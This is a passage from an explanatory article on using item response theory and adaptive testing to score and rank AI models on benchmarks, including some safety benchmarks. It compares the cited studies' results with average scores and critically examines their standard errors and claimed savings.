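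This precision depends on both models answering the same questions. If A and B each answered a separate random sample of 100 questions, one of them might get more easy ones. The variance of an answer would then be 0.25 instead of 0.11, the standard error would rise from 0.047 to 0.070, and A would score higher than B only about 94 per cent of the time. Each model would need more than twice as many questions to restore the original precision. The 55 per cent of the variation that comes from question difficulty is noise when we compare models, and giving every model the same questions removes it.

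### When every model answers the same questions

When all models answer the same questions, correcting for difficulty changes almost nothing. The Rasch model estimates each model's ability from its total score alone, so it ranks the models exactly as their average scores do. Truong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ability and average score on Civil Comments. The correlation is presumably not exactly 1 because ability is a curved function of the average score.

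Response models that give some questions more weight than others can change the ranking, but usually not by much. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), abilities estimated with the two-parameter model had rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 with the models' safety scores on every benchmark. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) report a correlation of 0.986 between ability and average score on Meta's GIM benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. The correlation covers 47 configurations, which differ in the model or in settings such as how long the model can think.

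Most GIM problems allow partial credit, so the response model predicts the log-odds of the score, not the chance of a correct answer:

log-odds of the score = a(θ − b) + the judge's leniency + random error

Here a is the problem's discrimination and b is its difficulty. The judges are five language models, whose average scores differ by up to 8.2 percentage points.

Patel and colleagues give five reasons for using ability even when the average gives nearly the same ranking. Scores on different parts of the benchmark become comparable and come with suitable standard errors. Missing answers affect the scores less. The fitted difficulties and discriminations help identify questions that have become too easy. The log-odds scale stretches the differences between the top models. If a model returns nothing because of a timeout, the answer can count as missing instead of wrong.

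Ability estimates help with comparability and missing answers when models have answered different questions, but the timeout example is less convincing. GPT 5.4 failed to answer more often with its highest thinking budget than with the next one down, which lowered its average from 0.620 to 0.616. Its estimated ability rose from 1.21 to 1.23, which Patel and colleagues call the correct order. But the 95 per cent intervals are about ±0.05, and Patel and colleagues dismiss a gain of 0.012 for GPT 5.4 Pro as well within the standard error. Leaving the failed attempts out of the average would also be fair, unless they tended to fall on harder or easier problems. Whether to leave them out depends on the purpose of the score, since a user whose request times out still gets no answer.

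Even those intervals look too narrow. GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones, and Patel and colleagues estimated each configuration's ability separately on the two parts. The two estimates would typically differ by about 0.04 if the intervals were right, but the median difference was 0.13. One likely reason is that the standard-error formula treats five judges' marks for the same answers as independent evidence. Another is that models have different strengths, so a new set of problems changes their scores by more than chance alone would.

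Stretching the scale makes small differences near the top easier to see, but it doesn't make them more certain. On one safety benchmark, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that those models' fitted abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Taking the log-odds of the plain scores has a similar effect, turning 0.957 into 3.1 and 0.999 into 6.9. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, scores of 0.997 and 0.999 would mean three failures and one. The difference could easily be luck, although the two scores are 1.1 apart in log-odds.

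Truong and colleagues also used ability to track one model over time. In order of release, four versions of GPT-3.5 had abilities of 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63 on AIR-Bench, where a higher ability means refusing more harmful requests. The model's safety therefore rose once and then fell twice. Truong and colleagues date the last version to January 2023 instead of January 2024, which puts it first, and conclude that safety improved until June and then declined. If all four versions answered the same questions, their average scores would have shown the same pattern as their abilities.

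### When models answer different questions

Suppose model A answers a set of easy questions and scores 92 per cent, then answers a set of hard ones and scores 18 per cent. Its ability hasn't changed. The Rasch model gets nearly the same ability from either score by adding the log-odds of the score to the difficulty of the questions:

easy set: −2 + log(0.92/0.08) = 0.44

hard set: 2 + log(0.18/0.82) = 0.48

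A's true ability is 0.5, and the small differences come from rounding the percentages. Suppose A answers only the hard questions and B only the easy ones. B scores 82 per cent and A scores 18, so the weaker model's average is 64 points higher. Adding more questions of the same two kinds would only make us more confident in the wrong ranking.

Truong and colleagues tested this with real answers. For each dataset, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions each. They made a Rasch estimate of one model's ability from each set, using question difficulties fitted without that model, and also converted the model's average score on the set to log-odds. The Rasch estimates were close to the ability estimated from the whole dataset, while the converted averages were often far from it.

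This is better evidence about ability than an AUC within one model, because the result depends on the ability estimate. The test was still lenient, because Truong and colleagues counted a method as reliable if the full-dataset ability fell anywhere within the spread of its estimates, so a very noisy method could have passed. They used only one model per dataset and didn't report an average error. The average score had little chance of passing, since they had picked the sets for being unusually easy or hard.

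Kang (2026) used simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* to measure how much accuracy rankings lose. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlates with the true order, which is known because the data are simulated.

| Simulated setting | Cells filled | Gap between easiest and hardest test | Average score | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
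| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The errors in the averages came from which cells were missing, not just how many. The security products had fewer missing cells than the drugs or the cars but the worst ranking. In all three incomplete settings, a mediocre system took only easy tests and the best system took only or mostly hard ones. Random gaps would have made the averages noisier but not biased.

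The two-parameter model's near-perfect results are expected because Kang generated the data from that same model. It would probably do less well with real systems, which have different strengths. It also needs some overlap between the systems' tests, and every test in these simulations had results from at least three systems.

### Choosing questions to suit each model

An ability estimate that allows for difficulty can still be imprecise. Under the Rasch model, its standard error is about

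1 / √(Σ p(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the questions that the model answered. A hundred easy questions give A's ability a standard error of 0.38, and a hundred hard ones 0.26. A hundred questions of difficulty 0.5, which A has an even chance of answering correctly, give 0.20. Statisticians call p(1 − p) the Fisher information of the question. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, because we learn little from watching a model pass a question that it was almost certain to pass.

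Adaptive testing uses question difficulties estimated beforehand from other models' answers. The tester starts with a guess at the new model's ability and asks the question that the model has closest to a 50% predicted chance of answering correctly. After each answer, the tester re-estimates the ability and chooses the next question in the same way, so a model that keeps answering correctly soon gets harder questions. The test ends when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. Adaptive testing can't work without known difficulties, though knowing them hardly affects a ranking of models that all answered the same questions.

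Truong and colleagues compared adaptive testing with choosing questions at random. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in estimated abilities that doesn't come from estimation error. To reach a reliability of 0.95, adaptive testing needed 50 per cent fewer questions on average across their datasets, and 82 per cent fewer at best. The preprint reported 53 and 86 per cent.

Truong and colleagues ran this experiment on 200 simulated test takers rather than real AI models. They drew the test takers' abilities from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and presumably generated their answers from the Rasch model. Test takers simulated this way have no special strengths or weaknesses, and the difficulties used to choose their questions are exactly right, so real models could need more questions.

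One result, on AIR-Bench, doesn't fit this description. Adaptive testing reached a reliability of 0.95 after 31 questions. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, that reliability requires a total Fisher information of about 19. A question provides at most 0.25 under the Rasch model, so it should take at least 76 questions. The simulated abilities may have varied more than the paper describes, or the curve may have been steeper. Either could also have changed the savings.

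Truong and colleagues also tried the method on one real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from Civil Comments. They found that, over the first 200 questions, adaptive testing produced ability estimates considerably closer to the estimate from all the questions than random selection did.

Hofmann and colleagues provide much broader evidence from real models. They tested six language models at 61 to 94 points during training, using two-parameter models fitted to the results of 102 other language models. They measured the benefit of scoring by ability separately from the benefit of choosing questions adaptively. Rank error is the distance between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score jumped around from one point in training to the next. Lower values are better for both.

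| Choice of questions and score | Rank error: 10 / 100 / 500 questions | Fluctuation: 10 / 100 / 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average score | 20.0 / 16.9 / 9.1 | 29.0 / 19.8 / 10.2 |
| Random, ability | 14.1 / 10.6 / 8.4 | 18.2 / 17.8 / 10.9 |
| Adaptive, ability | 10.1 / 8.7 / 8.3 | 10.7 / 6.1 / 4.9 |

With 100 questions, scoring by ability accounts for most of the reduction in rank error, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. With 500 questions, all three methods have nearly the same rank error.

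Part of this improvement comes from using discrimination as well as difficulty. The two-parameter model gives less weight to questions with low discrimination, and adaptive testing mostly avoids them. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. A Rasch model can't avoid such questions this way.

Adaptive testing works less well for a model that is stronger than all the models used to estimate question difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test can't rank them by difficulty. The difficulty estimates therefore need regular updates as models improve.

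### Estimating a full score from a few answers

Testers often want only a rough estimate of a new model's score on the whole benchmark. The simplest estimate is the model's average score on a random sample of questions. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) compared this average with a Rasch model and their own method on four tasks from the HELM framework. The data covered up to 95 models, and the predictions for each model used only models from other families.

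Their own method uses stored answers from earlier models. It converts the answers to embeddings or answer codes, places models that answered similarly close together on an eight-dimensional map, and uses regression to predict a model's score from its position. The table shows the average error in percentage points after 16 and 64 questions.

| Method | LegalBench | MedQA | MATH | WMT-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
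| Average score of the other models | 9.3 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Average on the sample | 9.6 / 4.8 | 8.7 / 4.3 | 7.9 / 3.9 | 3.5 / 2.0 |
| Rasch model | 8.0 / 3.9 | 7.3 / 3.6 | 6.5 / 3.1 | 13.3 / 12.8 |
| Similarity to earlier models | 5.1 / 3.4 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 8.2 / 7.0 | 1.9 / 1.6 |

On the law, medicine and mathematics tasks, the Rasch model's error after 16 questions was about 17 per cent lower than that of the sample average. Because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the sample average would need roughly 45 per cent more questions to match the Rasch model. Knowing the difficulty of each question helps because the model can correct for samples that happen to be easy or hard.

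The Rasch model failed on WMT-14, a translation task. Even after 64 questions, its error was more than twice the error from ignoring the new model's answers and predicting the average of the other models. The error hardly changed between 16 and 64 questions, though it would have roughly halved if the cause had been too few answers. WMT-14 scores each translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference translation, and the Rasch model is designed for answers that are either right or wrong. A latent-trait model for partial credit, like the one Patel and colleagues used for GIM, might have done better.

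When a model has answered very few questions, ignoring its answers and using the average of the other models can give a better estimate. After four questions on MedQA, the sample average was off by 17.7 points and the Rasch model by 15.5, compared with 13.1 for the average of the other models. Helm and colleagues estimated ability by maximum likelihood, which makes no allowance for a lucky run of answers. A prior would have pulled the estimates towards that of a typical model.

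Krumdick and colleagues did use a prior, but on a harder problem. They predicted new models' scores on 112 tasks from answers to questions on other tasks. The sample average is little help here because the new model has not answered any questions from the task being predicted. Another simple alternative is ridge regression, which doesn't estimate ability or difficulty. It is fitted on 55 training models to relate their answers to the sampled questions to their average score on each target task.

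The best results with few questions came from combining adaptive testing with a latent-trait model that has one general ability and three more specific ones. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because each target score is an average of only 128 answers, so chance alone could add an error of up to about 3.5 points. Errors of this size are small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rank models with similar scores.

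Modeling more abilities didn't always help. When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the questions in advance, a two-parameter model with a single ability did about as well as models with more abilities until the sample reached 32 questions. The latent-trait models also differed much less when the new questions came from tasks that the AI model had already been tested on. Regression did best when all the sampled questions came from one task, and it did better than the latent-trait models when the researchers chose 1,024 questions in advance. With that much data, regression can learn directly how the answers relate to each score, without assuming that a few abilities explain them.

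Some questions take far more tokens to answer than others, so the number of questions can also be a misleading measure of how much computation a test needs. Krumdick and colleagues therefore chose questions by their expected information divided by their expected number of tokens. This reduced the tokens needed for an average error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.
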